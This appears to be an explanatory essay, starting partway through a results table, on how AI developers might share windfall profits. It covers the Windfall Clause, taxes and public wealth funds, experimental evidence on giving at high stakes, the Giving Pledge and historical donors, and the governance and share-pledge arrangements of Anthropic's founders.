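| 0.105 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.675 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| 0.68 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.61 |

Everyone gains, including the winner. The half that the winner keeps is worth about 0.34 to it, slightly less than the 0.375 it would expect without a clause, but the donated half is worth another 0.27 because w is low. The second row uses the 10.5% that a company earning 2% of world output would owe under the 2020 rates, and this share barely improves safety. Under those rates a company would never give away as much as half of its total profit, so the clause would need to be much stricter to have the effect in the worked example.

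#### What the model assumes

The result depends heavily on w. If w is 0.2, a company values a donated dollar 80% as much as one it keeps. Founders who have already promised to give away most of their wealth might feel this way, but most shareholders would not. If w were 0.7, pledging half of the prize would reduce the winner's payoff from 0.375 to about 0.32.

Bova and colleagues also assume that every company signs and keeps its promise. To get everyone to join, they suggest the clause take effect only after all competitors have signed, so that no company is bound alone. In the version described here, the companies know one another's capabilities during the race, and none can earn a windfall without risking a disaster. A company that was sure its own AI was safe would see less reason to give up profits for this protection.

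In the model, companies have more reason to join as the race becomes more dangerous, for example because there are more competitors. Bova and colleagues also find that a company rarely wants to leave the clause after learning who is ahead. The exception is a leader so far ahead that it would choose full safety anyway, because the clause costs it money without making it any safer. In the model, closely matched rivals therefore have a good reason to sign, but a dominant company, which is the most likely to earn a windfall, has none.

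### How the clause could fail

A competitor that refused to sign could offer investors higher returns, which would put the companies that signed at a disadvantage. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest paying the distributor in non-voting shares instead of cash, and letting the company sell new investors shares with a prior claim on the profits. This would make it easier to raise money, but the more of these shares a company sold, the less would be left for the public. If the clause took effect only after every company had signed, it would avoid the disadvantage, but any one company could block it.

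A signatory might also try to move its profits out of reach, but O'Keefe and colleagues answer the obvious tricks fairly well. The contract can count the profits of every subsidiary, wherever it earns them. A company cannot lawfully empty its accounts by paying dividends before it has covered its debts, including what it owes the distributor. If it sells its AI to a company that has not signed, the proceeds count as profit.

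Stopping a company from spending the money would be harder. An AI developer can put hundreds of billions of dollars into computing power and report little profit for years, even while its shares become extremely valuable. O'Keefe and colleagues consider basing payments on the company's market value, because managers have little desire to reduce it. But a company might then owe money while making a loss.

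Enforcement is the most serious problem, because any company that owed large sums would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world. It could hire the best lawyers, or bribe or threaten officials. O'Keefe and colleagues propose choosing courts with wide reach, making the company pay the distributor's legal costs, and giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in court. They admit that no contract can guarantee the rule of law. The clause would probably bind a rich company in a functioning legal system, but it offers little protection against a company more powerful than the courts.

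Some people object that a private contract should not decide who benefits from such a large share of the world's income. Elections and public oversight of the distributor would partly address this objection, but the companies would still negotiate the terms. O'Keefe and colleagues also accepted that their proposal shares profits without sharing control of the AI. They were "not very confident" that anyone should adopt the clause, and presented it as one option among several.

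### Taxes, public funds and wider ownership

#### Taxing the windfall

A tax would apply to every company in a country, whether or not it had agreed to pay, and elected governments would decide how to spend the money. A tax could also raise more than the clause. The US federal tax rate on company profits is 21%, so a company with $1.18 trillion of taxable profit would owe about $249 billion, more than twenty times what it would owe under the clause. Some developers support higher taxes. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested paying for a basic income with taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher tax on capital gains.

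But governments spend most of their revenue at home, so if the successful companies were American, people elsewhere would get little from taxing them. O'Keefe and colleagues also expected companies to lobby against new taxes, and to do so more successfully once they were extremely rich. They saw the clause as an addition to taxes, though they would let a fair global tax replace it.

#### A public wealth fund

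In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public fund that would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and pay the returns to citizens. According to The Decoder, the proposal left policymakers and AI companies to decide who would pay for the fund. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the company's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", so the proposal did not commit OpenAI to contributing anything.

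Unlike the clause, a shareholding has value long before anyone earns a windfall. If a company distributed all of its profit, a fund with 5% of the shares would receive more than the clause's distributor at yearly profits below about $1.5 trillion, and less above that. The main difficulty is getting the shares. A government could buy them at great expense, accept them as a gift or take them, but investors would fight a seizure in court.

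#### Open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) instead proposes letting people worldwide buy shares in the companies developing AGI. Governments would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them or impose confiscatory taxes. Foreign governments could invest too, which might give them less reason to race against the companies or sabotage them. Bostrom describes the model as "basically the status quo" and does not claim to be very confident in it.

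He argues that it would spread the gains more widely than an American government project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. If only Americans shared in a national project, and all of them equally, the global coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for stock ownership today is 0.90–0.92.

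Both figures are extremely high, and the second probably makes his model look better than it is, because ownership of a young AI company is much more concentrated than ownership of shares in general. Anthropic, for example, sold only about 7% of itself to the public in November. Buyers also get a bargain only if the company does better than the market expected. People with no savings get nothing directly, though Bostrom suggests that charities and governments could buy shares for them, and points out that ordinary taxes would continue. His model may well help keep the peace between countries, but the founders and early investors would give up very little under it.

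### Has any developer signed?

As of December 2026, no AI developer is known to have signed a Windfall Clause, including OpenAI, which helped pay for the 2020 report. The nearest equivalent was OpenAI's limit on returns, which it later abandoned.

Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund resembles the clause in that the company may add to the fund's initial 5% of shares if its valuation reaches certain milestones, Pollard and Grantham-Philips report. But the fund is part of Anthropic, which has not yet explained in detail who will benefit. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor they interviewed, called the announcement "more of an intention to do things in the future". The founders' separate pledge is legally weaker still, as the title of Canelakes (2026), *'Voluntary, revocable'*, indicates.

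These arrangements could still raise more money than the clause. The OpenAI Foundation owns roughly a quarter of OpenAI, and that stake would entitle it to more than a distributor would receive under the clause's 2020 rates, unless OpenAI's profits exceeded a tenth of world output. But these arrangements lack an independent recipient with a contract it can enforce.

O'Keefe and colleagues warned in 2020 that companies would become less willing to sign a Windfall Clause as a windfall became more likely. Companies have also found that they can win some of the same goodwill by setting up their own funds, whose terms they can decide later.

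## Whether people give less when more is at stake

Companies may well become less willing to share a windfall as it comes closer. Individual founders' behavior is harder to predict, because two plausible arguments about it lead to opposite conclusions.

The simpler argument is that giving costs more as the sum grows. A promise to give away 80% costs $800,000 if the sum is $1 million and $8 billion if it is $10 billion. A person may be willing to give up $800,000 for a principle but not $8 billion.

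However, giving money away affects a very rich person's daily life less. The founder with $10 billion still has $2 billion after giving away $8 billion, more than almost anyone could spend on comfort, while the person with $1 million may have to postpone retirement.

### What it costs to give away 80%

Economists express the second argument with a utility function, a formula that converts a person's wealth, W, into well-being. Someone who gives away 80% keeps 0.2W, so they lose the difference between the well-being from W and the well-being from 0.2W.

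If well-being is the natural logarithm of wealth, a person with wealth W who gives away 80% of it loses ln W − ln 0.2W = ln 5, or about 1.61, in well-being. This loss doesn't depend on W, so it is the same for a teacher with $50,000 in savings as for a founder with $10 billion.

If well-being is −1/W, where W is wealth in millions of dollars, it rises towards zero as wealth grows but never reaches it, and extra money soon adds almost nothing. Giving away 80% of one's wealth then lowers well-being by 5/W − 1/W = 4/W, which shrinks as W grows. The loss is 0.4 for someone with $10 million and 0.0004 for someone with $10 billion.

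The two formulas differ in their curvature, which measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as wealth grows. The curvature is 1 for the logarithm and 2 for −1/W. Giving away a fixed share of wealth gets easier as wealth grows if the curvature is above 1, and harder if it is below 1.

| Utility function | Curvature | Cost of giving 80% at $10 billion, compared with $10 million |
|---|---|---|
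| √W | 0.5 | 32 times as high |
| ln W | 1 | The same |
| Estimate from surveys | 1.26 | About one-sixth |
| −1/W | 2 | One-thousandth |

Richard Layard and colleagues made the survey estimate by comparing people's incomes with how happy they said they were. *Inequality and Social Rank* applies it to a fairly unequal country, where moving a quarter of the richest tenth's income to the poorest tenth would raise the well-being of the poorest by about 11% and lower that of the richest by about 1%.

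The second argument is right if that curvature also holds for great wealth, but this is a big assumption. The estimate is for income, and surveys include very few billionaires. We also don't know exactly how people turn their feelings into a number on a scale, a problem that *Inequality, well-being, and the problem of the unknown reporting function* discusses. People near the top of a ten-point scale can't report much improvement even if they feel it.

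A more serious objection is that wealth also buys influence and rank. A billionaire can finance a political campaign, buy a newspaper or start a rocket company, and the value of such things may not diminish as the value of a bigger house does. Suppose we add 0.001 × W to the logarithmic formula to represent influence, again with W in millions. For someone with $10 million, giving away 80% lowers comfort by 1.61 and influence by only 0.008. For someone with $10 billion, comfort still falls by 1.61 but influence falls by 8, so the total loss is about six times as large. A founder who believes that AI will decide the future may value influence more than most rich people do.

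A person's rank in wealth depends on what other people have. If all the founders of a company gave away the same share of their wealth, their ranking among themselves would not change, so a joint promise should be easier to keep than a solitary one. Large gifts can also earn the giver status, as Andrew Carnegie's libraries did.

### Sharing games with larger stakes

Experimenters have tested the first argument mainly with two games. In a dictator game, one person receives money and decides how much to give to another person, who has no say. In an ultimatum game, the other person can reject the offer, and then neither gets anything.

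*Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) combined 31 comparisons of low and high stakes, with 3,233 participants. In dictator games, people offered a smaller share when the stakes were high, but the difference was only about 0.15 standard deviations (by convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large). In ultimatum games the difference was close to zero, perhaps because people with more to lose were also more afraid of rejection.

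The high stakes in the dictator games were usually small, however, with a median of $20, and were typically 4.5 times the low stakes. The effect seemed to grow as the gap between the stakes widened, though the evidence for this was borderline. On the trend line, multiplying the stakes by 100 gives a difference of 0.44. The line is drawn through only 18 results, so it can't support a prediction as far outside them as a rise from $10 to $10 billion. Extended that far, it would give a difference of 2.1, which would mean that hardly anyone gave a large share.

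A later experiment used larger sums and is closer to the founders' situation, because participants had to promise part of a prize before knowing whether they would win it. Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues (2021), in *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes*, asked 516 Spanish students how much of a lottery prize they would give to charity. Each student was asked about one of three prizes, did not know the odds of winning and could not change the decision afterwards.

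| Prize | Average promised gift | Share of the prize | Students who promised nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| €5 | €2.40 | 48% | 21% |
| €100 | €26.19 | 26% | 35% |
| €1,000 | €219.88 | 22% | 18% |

The students promised much more money as the prize grew, but a smaller share of it. The proportion who promised more than half fell from 37% to 4%, and only 2% promised the whole €1,000, which was about a month's pay for a young Spaniard. Brañas-Garza and colleagues conclude that people in experiments give everything away largely because the sums offered are usually small. The €100 figures are a little less reliable than the others, because the students in that group took part online during the first week of Spain's COVID-19 lockdown.

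#### Paying for a principle in Indian villages

An ultimatum game also shows what people will give up for a principle, since a responder who rejects an insulting offer gives up money. In *Stakes matter in ultimatum games*, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues tested whether people would still do this when the sum was large. In eight villages in north-east India, 458 people each played once, for 20, 200, 2,000 or 20,000 rupees. The top stake was worth about $410, or 1,600 hours' pay.

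People rarely make very low offers in this game, so the instructions encouraged such offers by explaining why a responder who cared only about money would accept almost anything. Most offers were then below 30% of the total. *The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games* (Karagözoğlu and Urhan, 2016) reports that responders who had received no extra money beforehand rejected 46% of offers at stakes of 20 rupees, 36% at 200, 20% at 2,000 and none at 20,000. *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), a summary of the study, reports one rejection in all 24 games at the top stake.

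This is the best experimental evidence for the first argument. A fifth of 20 rupees was a small sum, but a fifth of 20,000 rupees was about 40 days' wages, and villagers who resented that offer took it anyway. However, they were poor, and the money would have changed their lives. The sample of 24 games is also small.

### Lost wallets and gifts of $10,000

In another experiment, people were more likely to try to return a lost wallet when it held more money. Alain Cohn and colleagues handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets to staff at banks, hotels, post offices and similar places in 355 cities in 40 countries. Staff contacted the owners of 40% of the wallets without cash and 51% of those containing $13.45, according to The Economist. In three countries the researchers also tried $94.15, and the rate rose to 72%, according to PBS's *Humans are surprisingly honest when it comes to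 returning lost wallets*. Most of the economists and members of the public asked to guess the result had predicted the opposite.

The abstract, quoted in Schneier's *Research on Human Honesty* (2019), attributes the result to two motives. The staff cared about the owner, and they did not want to see themselves as thieves, a feeling that gets stronger as the sum grows. This applies to an AI founder only if the founder thinks the money belongs to somebody else. The people who ran the polio charity probably saw their vaccine that way, because donors had already paid for it. A founder who has taken risks for years and legally owns the shares is unlikely to feel like a thief for keeping them.

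In *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?*, Ryan Dwyer, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues followed 200 people in seven countries who each received $10,000 from a pair of wealthy donors, the largest sum in any of these studies. Recipients spent an average of over $6,400 on purchases that benefited others, including almost $1,700 in donations to charity. The researchers asked half of the recipients to describe their spending on Twitter and the other half to keep it private. Both groups were about equally generous, so a wish to look good does not seem to explain the result.

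But $6,400 overstates how much they gave away, since a purchase that benefits others may be a family meal or a present for a partner. Their donations to charity, 17% of the money, are more comparable to a founder's pledge. The participants also had to spend everything within three months, according to Big Think, so they could not save any of it. They were not typical people either, because TED, the organisation known for its online talks, recruited them from English-speaking Twitter users, as Pinker explains in *How Happy Can a Windfall Make You?* People who have just received money from a stranger may also feel that they should pass some of it on.

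### Millionaires with €100

None of the participants so far was rich. Paul Smeets, Rob Bauer and Uri Gneezy recruited clients of a Dutch private bank who had at least €1 million in their accounts, and gave each of them €100 to divide with either another millionaire or somebody who earned less than €12,500 a year. When the recipient was poor, the millionaires gave away €71.40 on average, and 45.6% gave everything, according to the Rotman School of Management. In most dictator games, people give less than a third.

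The millionaires offered only about €64 even when the poor recipient could reject the offer. Maastricht University's *Millionaires are happy to give* interprets this as a difference between giving and negotiating, and advises charities not to set a minimum donation.

The result fits the second argument, because €100 is worth very little to a millionaire. It is one ten-thousandth of €1 million, the same share as €2 out of €20,000 in savings. For the same reason, the result is almost no evidence about large gifts. Rich Dutch people's donations of their own money are better evidence. According to ABN AMRO's *Wealthy people donate almost €8000 to charities*, wealthy people in paid employment gave about 0.5% of their capital a year, and those who had inherited their wealth gave 0.1%.

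However, Stefan Schmukle and colleagues found that people with high incomes were no less generous than people with low incomes, even where inequality was high. They used large representative surveys from the United States, Germany and a group of 30 countries (abstract reproduced in Bownds, 2019). But we can learn little about billionaires from these samples either.

### From thousands of dollars to billions

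The largest experimental sum, $10,000, is a millionth of $10 billion. No experiment described here varied the stakes by more than a factor of 1,000, so any prediction about founders extrapolates far beyond the range tested.

A larger budget would not solve the problem completely, because people judge a sum relative to others they have in view. Contestants on the British television show *Golden Balls* decided whether to share a jackpot, which averaged over $20,000, or try to take all of it. They were remarkably willing to share a few hundred or a few thousand dollars, sums most people would take seriously, apparently because they had seen much larger ones earlier in the show. A founder surrounded by billionaires might likewise give away $100 million without much thought but keep the next $10 billion.

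The experiments also differ from an enormous windfall in that none of them made anyone rich. The Dutch millionaires were already rich, but they had only €100 to divide. A student who gave away 80% of €1,000 would lose money for rent, so the first argument applies fully to that student and the second hardly applies. To test the second argument, an experimenter would have to make people so rich that money no longer affected their comfort, and then see how much they gave.

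Earlier research had also found that people give less of what they have earned, so Larney and colleagues left out games in which participants had earned their stake. Their results may therefore not apply to founders, most of whom would say they earned their shares.

The experiments therefore suggest that as founders' wealth grows, they will give larger amounts but a smaller share. They also give some reason to doubt promises as high as the 80% that Anthropic's founders have made, since so few students would promise even half of €1,000. But the behaviour of existing billionaires deserves much more weight.

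### The Giving Pledge

Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started the Giving Pledge in 2010. Signatories promise to give most of their wealth to charity, during their lives or in their wills. The pledge is a moral commitment, not a contract, so signatories can revoke it, and nobody audits it. By 2025 more than 250 individuals, couples and families had signed, including two people who later became central to the AI industry's wealth, Elon Musk in 2012 and Sam Altman in 2024.

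The Institute for Policy Studies, a left-wing American think tank that favours higher taxes on the rich, estimated in *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025) that the 57 Americans who signed the pledge in 2010 had given away $206 billion. But the 32 who were still billionaires together owned $908 billion, 283% more than in 2010, or 166% more after inflation. About 80% of the donations had gone to private foundations, which may take decades to spend the money.

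The Institute judged that only one living couple among the original signatories, former hedge fund manager John Arnold and his wife Laura, had already kept the promise. By its count, eight of the 22 deceased signatories had given away at least half of their wealth.

The Giving Pledge's staff called the report misleading and said that its data were incomplete and left out some kinds of giving. Several points can be made in the signatories' defence:

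- Those who are still alive have not broken anything, because the pledge allows them to give in their wills.
- The figure of 283% describes only people who were still billionaires. Anyone who had given away enough to drop below $1 billion was no longer in that group.
- American share prices rose more than fivefold over the same fifteen years, while the billionaires' wealth rose less than fourfold. They may have fallen behind the market partly because of their gifts.

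By mid-2025 Buffett had given away shares worth more than $60 billion when donated, more than his entire fortune when he began in 2006. He was still worth about $150 billion, because the shares he kept had continued to rise. Someone whose wealth grows by 10% a year keeps getting richer unless they give away all of that growth. The founders of a successful AI company could easily have the same problem, even if they intend to give.

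Pledgers who have died provide stronger evidence, because they can no longer decide to give more. Estates take years to settle and some bequests are private, so more than eight may have kept their pledge. Still, if more than half fell short of a public promise to give away most of their wealth, a typical billionaire's pledge deserves considerable doubt.

Some living signatories have also changed their minds. Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle, promised in 2010 to give away at least 95% of his wealth. In 2025, when he was one of the two or three richest people in the world, he announced that he had amended his pledge and would concentrate on a for-profit institute he had founded in Oxford. The investor Peter Thiel, who never signed, has encouraged others to leave. In lectures that Reuters reported in 2025, he said he had urged Musk to withdraw, arguing that the money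 would otherwise go to left-wing charities. In 2026 he told the *New York Times* that he had made a similar case to about a dozen signatories.

Thiel's argument is about who will spend the money, not about comfort, which suggests that the objection about influence is the one to worry about. A billionaire who fears that giving money away will strengthen political opponents has a reason to keep it even without needing it.

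### Chuck Feeney's completed gift

Chuck Feeney is the clearest case of a billionaire who gave away nearly everything. He and Robert Miller founded Duty Free Shoppers in 1960, and it became extremely profitable by selling to travellers, especially Japanese tourists. In 1984 Feeney secretly transferred his whole stake, 38.75% of the company, to a foundation later called the Atlantic Philanthropies, and kept less than $5 million.

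The foundation gave away about $8 billion, much of it to universities, hospitals and peace efforts in Ireland, and closed in 2020 after spending all its money. Feeney signed the Giving Pledge in 2011, spent his last years in a rented flat in San Francisco, and died in 2023.

The case passes all four tests of a renunciation. Feeney owned the shares, knew they were worth hundreds of millions of dollars, was under no pressure and took nothing comparable in return. He received little admiration at first because the gift stayed secret until 1997. *Forbes* still listed him among the richest Americans four years after he gave the money away. His explanation to the *New York Times* was the second argument in its simplest form: "I simply decided I had enough money."

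Feeney's gift was also large enough to be relevant. The $8 billion his foundation distributed is about 40% of what the average Anthropic founder's shares were worth at November's sale price. He made the gift irrevocable long before the company was sold, so unlike the signatories who are waiting to write a will, he could not reconsider when the shares rose in value.

But he was unusual even among people in the same position. Miller owned as much of Duty Free Shoppers as Feeney did and kept his shares, so a founder's character and beliefs may matter more than the size of the fortune. Giving also varied a century earlier, when Carnegie gave away about $350 million, the bulk of his fortune, while the railway owner Cornelius Vanderbilt gave comparatively little apart from $1 million for a university, according to The New Indian Express's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026).

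## Giving away money while keeping control

Chuck Feeney gave his fortune to a foundation in 1984, but for decades afterwards he helped decide how the foundation spent it. An owner can give up some rights over a company or a technology and keep others. Three of them matter here:

- Income is the right to the profits.
- Ownership is the right to the asset itself, including the right to sell it or leave it to one's children.
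- Control is the power to decide what the company or technology does.

An ordinary share gives its owner some claim on a company's money and some control over the company. A company can separate these rights by issuing different classes of share, as Anthropic has done. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away most of their income and ownership but have arranged to keep control. Earlier owners divided these rights in other ways.

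### Abbe, Chouinard and Szilard

In 1866 Carl Zeiss, an instrument maker in Jena, Germany, hired the physicist Ernst Abbe to design microscopes by calculation instead of trial and error. Abbe became a partner and grew rich. After Zeiss died in 1888, Abbe set up a foundation, and in 1891 he transferred to it his shares in the firm and in the glassworks he had started with Otto Schott. He stayed on as a salaried manager.

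Abbe's father had worked up to sixteen hours a day in a spinning mill. The statutes Abbe wrote for the foundation in 1896 gave employees paid holidays, pensions and a share of the profits. They capped managers' pay at ten times the average for experienced workers and allowed surplus money to go to the University of Jena and other public purposes.

Like Feeney, Abbe passes all four tests of a renunciation. He kept a good deal of control, since he helped run the firm until 1903 and deliberately made the foundation's statutes hard to change. But he could not have taken the money back, because the statutes bound him too and government officials supervised the foundation.

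The foundation still owns Zeiss and Schott, so this is perhaps the best precedent for a scientist giving away a successful technology company. But Abbe's rules dealt much more with how the firm treated its workers and spent its profits than with what it made. Zeiss supplied gunsights and rangefinders to the German armed forces in both world wars, and used forced labour in the second.

Yvon Chouinard, the founder of the outdoor clothing company Patagonia, separated votes from profits more cleanly. In September 2022 he and his family irrevocably gave away the whole company, then worth about $3 billion. The voting shares, 2% of the total, went to a trust that the family and its advisers oversee. The nonvoting shares, the other 98%, went to a nonprofit that spends Patagonia's spare profits, about $100 million a year, on protecting the environment.

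Chouinard had considered selling the company and donating the proceeds, but feared a new owner would abandon its values. The family paid about $17.5 million in tax on its gift to the trust. Critics said that a sale would have cost the family hundreds of millions in tax, and that the family had kept control. Both points are fair, but the family permanently gave up the income.

The physicist Leo Szilard gave up control as well. In London in 1933, he realised that if an atom hit by one neutron emitted two, the reaction could multiply and release enormous energy. In 1934 he filed a patent application that described how a large enough mass of material could explode. Patents normally become public, so Szilard tried to assign his to the British government, which could keep it secret. The War Office saw no reason for secrecy, but the Admiralty accepted the patent in 1936, and it stayed secret until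 1949.

Szilard probably lost little money. He did not yet know which element would work, and British patents lasted sixteen years, so his would have expired before the first commercial nuclear power station opened in 1956. He gave the patent up because he feared what others would do with it.

Secrecy gained very little time. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, and physicists in several countries then saw that a chain reaction might be possible. Szilard asked them not to publish their measurements, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway in the spring of 1939. Szilard then urged the American government to act before Germany did, and worked on the American bomb project. In July 1945 he and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan before publishing surrender terms and giving Japan a chance to accept them.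 The petition did not reach Truman before the bombing. Szilard had trusted governments with the technology but had almost no influence over how they used it.

### The pledge by Anthropic's founders

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares. Those shares were worth $112 billion at the $83 offer price, according to an Associated Press estimate that Canelakes cites. The founders would keep about $28 billion, or $4 billion each on average. Sataua reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, set out the pledge in a January essay that warned of a concentration of wealth that "will break society".

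The pledge is revocable, and the founders have not decided when they will give, how much or to whom. A lock-up agreement restricts their share sales for up to a year from November 18, 2026, although it may release some of their shares after about 180 days. The first real evidence of whether they mean to keep the pledge will therefore probably come in 2027.

According to Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), the founders sold 23.65 million shares in the public offering, about 1.4% of their holdings, for nearly $2 billion. If they count this money towards the pledge, their first gifts could come sooner than the lock-up would otherwise allow.

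Anthropic's employees are likely to give earlier. About half of them take part in a donation programme, in which the company matches pledged shares three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. Canelakes cites a *TechCrunch* estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion in shares, which the company would match with roughly $53 billion at a share price of $95. Many of these shares may go into donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity whose donors recommend when and to whom it makes grants. Donors give up income and ownership at once but keep much of the control over the money. The law sets no minimum payout, so the money could stay there for years.

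### Who controls Anthropic

Founders who give away shares normally lose votes. In 2015 Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, promised to give away 99% of their Facebook shares. The next year Facebook proposed issuing shares without votes, which would have let Zuckerberg fund his philanthropy and still control the company. Shareholders sued, and Facebook dropped the plan in 2017.

Anthropic's founders have arranged in advance to keep control while giving away money. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that in September 2026 the company was asking its shareholders to approve a special class of share for the founders. The founders' company, the Founder LLC, now holds the single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the general vote. New ordinary shares do not dilute that percentage, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's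 IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026).

A founder remains a member of the Founder LLC by keeping at least 2% of the ordinary shares they held at the time of the public sale. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the founders held about 240 million shares each. A founder could therefore give away all but 4.8 million shares, worth about $400 million, and still help decide how the LLC votes. If all seven kept only that minimum, they would together own less than 0.2% of a company valued at $1.5 trillion but still have a majority of the general vote.

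The founders can give away this money without losing power, which removes one common reason for breaking a promise to give. It also means we can't infer from the pledge whether they would ever give up power.

The founders have to act as a group. If most of them can't agree, the votes of the Class F share follow those of the ordinary shares. A founder leaves the LLC by quitting Anthropic, dying or selling too many shares, and can also lose membership for misconduct or another "cause", according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by Ya Libnan. Lichtenberg writes that the Class F share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining. Reuters also counts the founders' successors toward the three, which could make the arrangement last much longer.

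#### The trust's four seats

The general vote elects only three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four, but one of those seats needs additional approval, as Zinner reports from the final prospectus.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted the trust because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue the directors of an ordinary company, so directors tend to put stockholders' financial interests first. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original plan, in which the trustees would choose one of five directors, then two and eventually three. The trust was to be a purpose trust, whose trustees pursue a stated aim instead of serving particular people.

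The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant at the time of the sale. The current four trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and choose new trustees after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board.

The trust has the stronger position on paper, because a majority of the board can normally dismiss the chief executive, but it may be weaker in practice. Popular AI notes that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, so they depend on the directors they choose. They have also been slow to fill seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in early October, before the share sale, one of the trust's four board seats was empty and the chief executive could break a tie. With three directors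 on each side, the trust had no working majority.

The more serious doubt is whether other people can overrule the trust. Before the sale, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that stockholders could apparently change or abolish it under terms Anthropic had not published. A legal paper described by Fortune (2026) also found that a supermajority of investors could end the trust. After reading the registration statement in October, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely. If he is right, the trust can restrain the founders only when a good part of the staff disagrees with them. That could still matter, as OpenAI's board learned in 2023 when most of the staff sided with Sam Altman.

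Ordinary investors have even less influence. According to the registration statement, quoted by Lichtenberg, they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Special voting rights are common. By one count, 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. But Anthropic is unusual in how little stock its founders need to keep.

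### The Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund on October 18, subject to stockholders' approval. They apparently approved it, because according to the registration statement of October 26, the company had contributed 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the total, worth about $70 billion at the offer price. The shares carry almost no vote, so the fund gives its future beneficiaries no say in the company.

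According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board can add another 2% of the company's shares for every 50% rise in its value above a baseline. *TechCrunch* reported that the baseline is the $83 offer price, so the first increase would come at $124.50 a share.

After that, the rule could mean two things. Each further step might require a rise of another $41.50, which is half the baseline, or a rise of 50% from the previous step. The difference becomes very large if the company does well.

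| Share price | Fund's stake if each step is $41.50 | Fund's stake if each step is 50% above the last |
|---|---|---|
| $83 | 5% | 5% |
| $124.50 | 7% | 7% |
| $166 | 9% | 7% |
| $415 | 21% | 11% |
| $830 | 41% | 15% |

Anthropic seems more likely to intend the reading in the right-hand column, because under the other reading the fund would own the whole company if the price rose about 25-fold. Both columns ignore dilution and show the most the rule allows, though the board doesn't have to add anything.

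The bottom row shows something close to a windfall. At $830 a share, Anthropic would be worth about $15 trillion. That is roughly what investors who want an 8% annual return would pay for a permanent profit of $1.2 trillion a year. If the company paid out all its profit, a 15% stake would earn $180 billion a year and a 5% stake $60 billion. The company would owe about $15 billion under the Windfall Clause's 2020 rates.

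But the fund is a limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic owns outright. Anthropic has in effect set shares aside, and its other shareholders lose nothing until the fund sells the shares, gives them away or pays out money that belongs to the shareholders. According to Pollard and Grantham-Philips, Anthropic can claim a tax deduction only once shares reach a public charity. That gives it at least a small incentive to donate them.

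Three days after the announcement, Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or when payments would start, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). The company promised more details in the coming months, together with a public benefit report. Canelakes found much the same on November 23, after the share sale. Anthropic had meanwhile pledged $50 million to charities in the San Francisco area, but not from the fund.

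| Giver | Income | Ownership | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ernst Abbe | Gave up, apart from a salary | Gave up | Kept in part, under fixed rules |
| The Chouinard family | Gave up | Gave up | Largely kept |
| Leo Szilard | Gave up | Gave up | Passed to the Admiralty |
| Anthropic's founders | Pledged 80% | Pledged 80% | Kept a majority of the general vote |
| Anthropic, through its fund | Has not given up yet | Has not given up yet | Kept |

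### Flexible or merely vague?

Anthropic says the fund, the founders and the employees have together committed about 20% of its shares to the public good. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, accused Anthropic of trying to win public favour while "still holding control and resisting disclosure". Phil Buchanan, who heads the Center for Effective Philanthropy, was more welcoming, but found the plans too abstract to discuss and warned against the arrogance of earlier technology billionaires. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor, pointed out that it will be hard to tell how the public benefits if the fund makes payments other than traditional charitable gifts.

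The company has a reasonable answer about the choice of an LLC. It wants to be able to pay people whose work AI disrupts, and Mittendorf agrees that a conventional charity could not make some of these payments. Anthropic has also ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations, whereas the nonprofit that receives Patagonia's profits may lobby. (Anthropic has given $40 million of other money this year to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.)

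However, an LLC has to disclose less about what it does and, unlike a private foundation, does not have to pay out 5% of its assets each year. The company could follow such rules voluntarily and still choose its recipients.

The argument for flexibility also does little to justify making the founders' pledge revocable. Nobody can sensibly decide today how to spend $112 billion over several decades, but a founder can give up the money for good and choose the recipients later, as Feeney did when he transferred his shares to a foundation. The founders could do the same when their lock-up ends. Until then, a revocable pledge lets them back out of giving at all, which does not help any future recipient.

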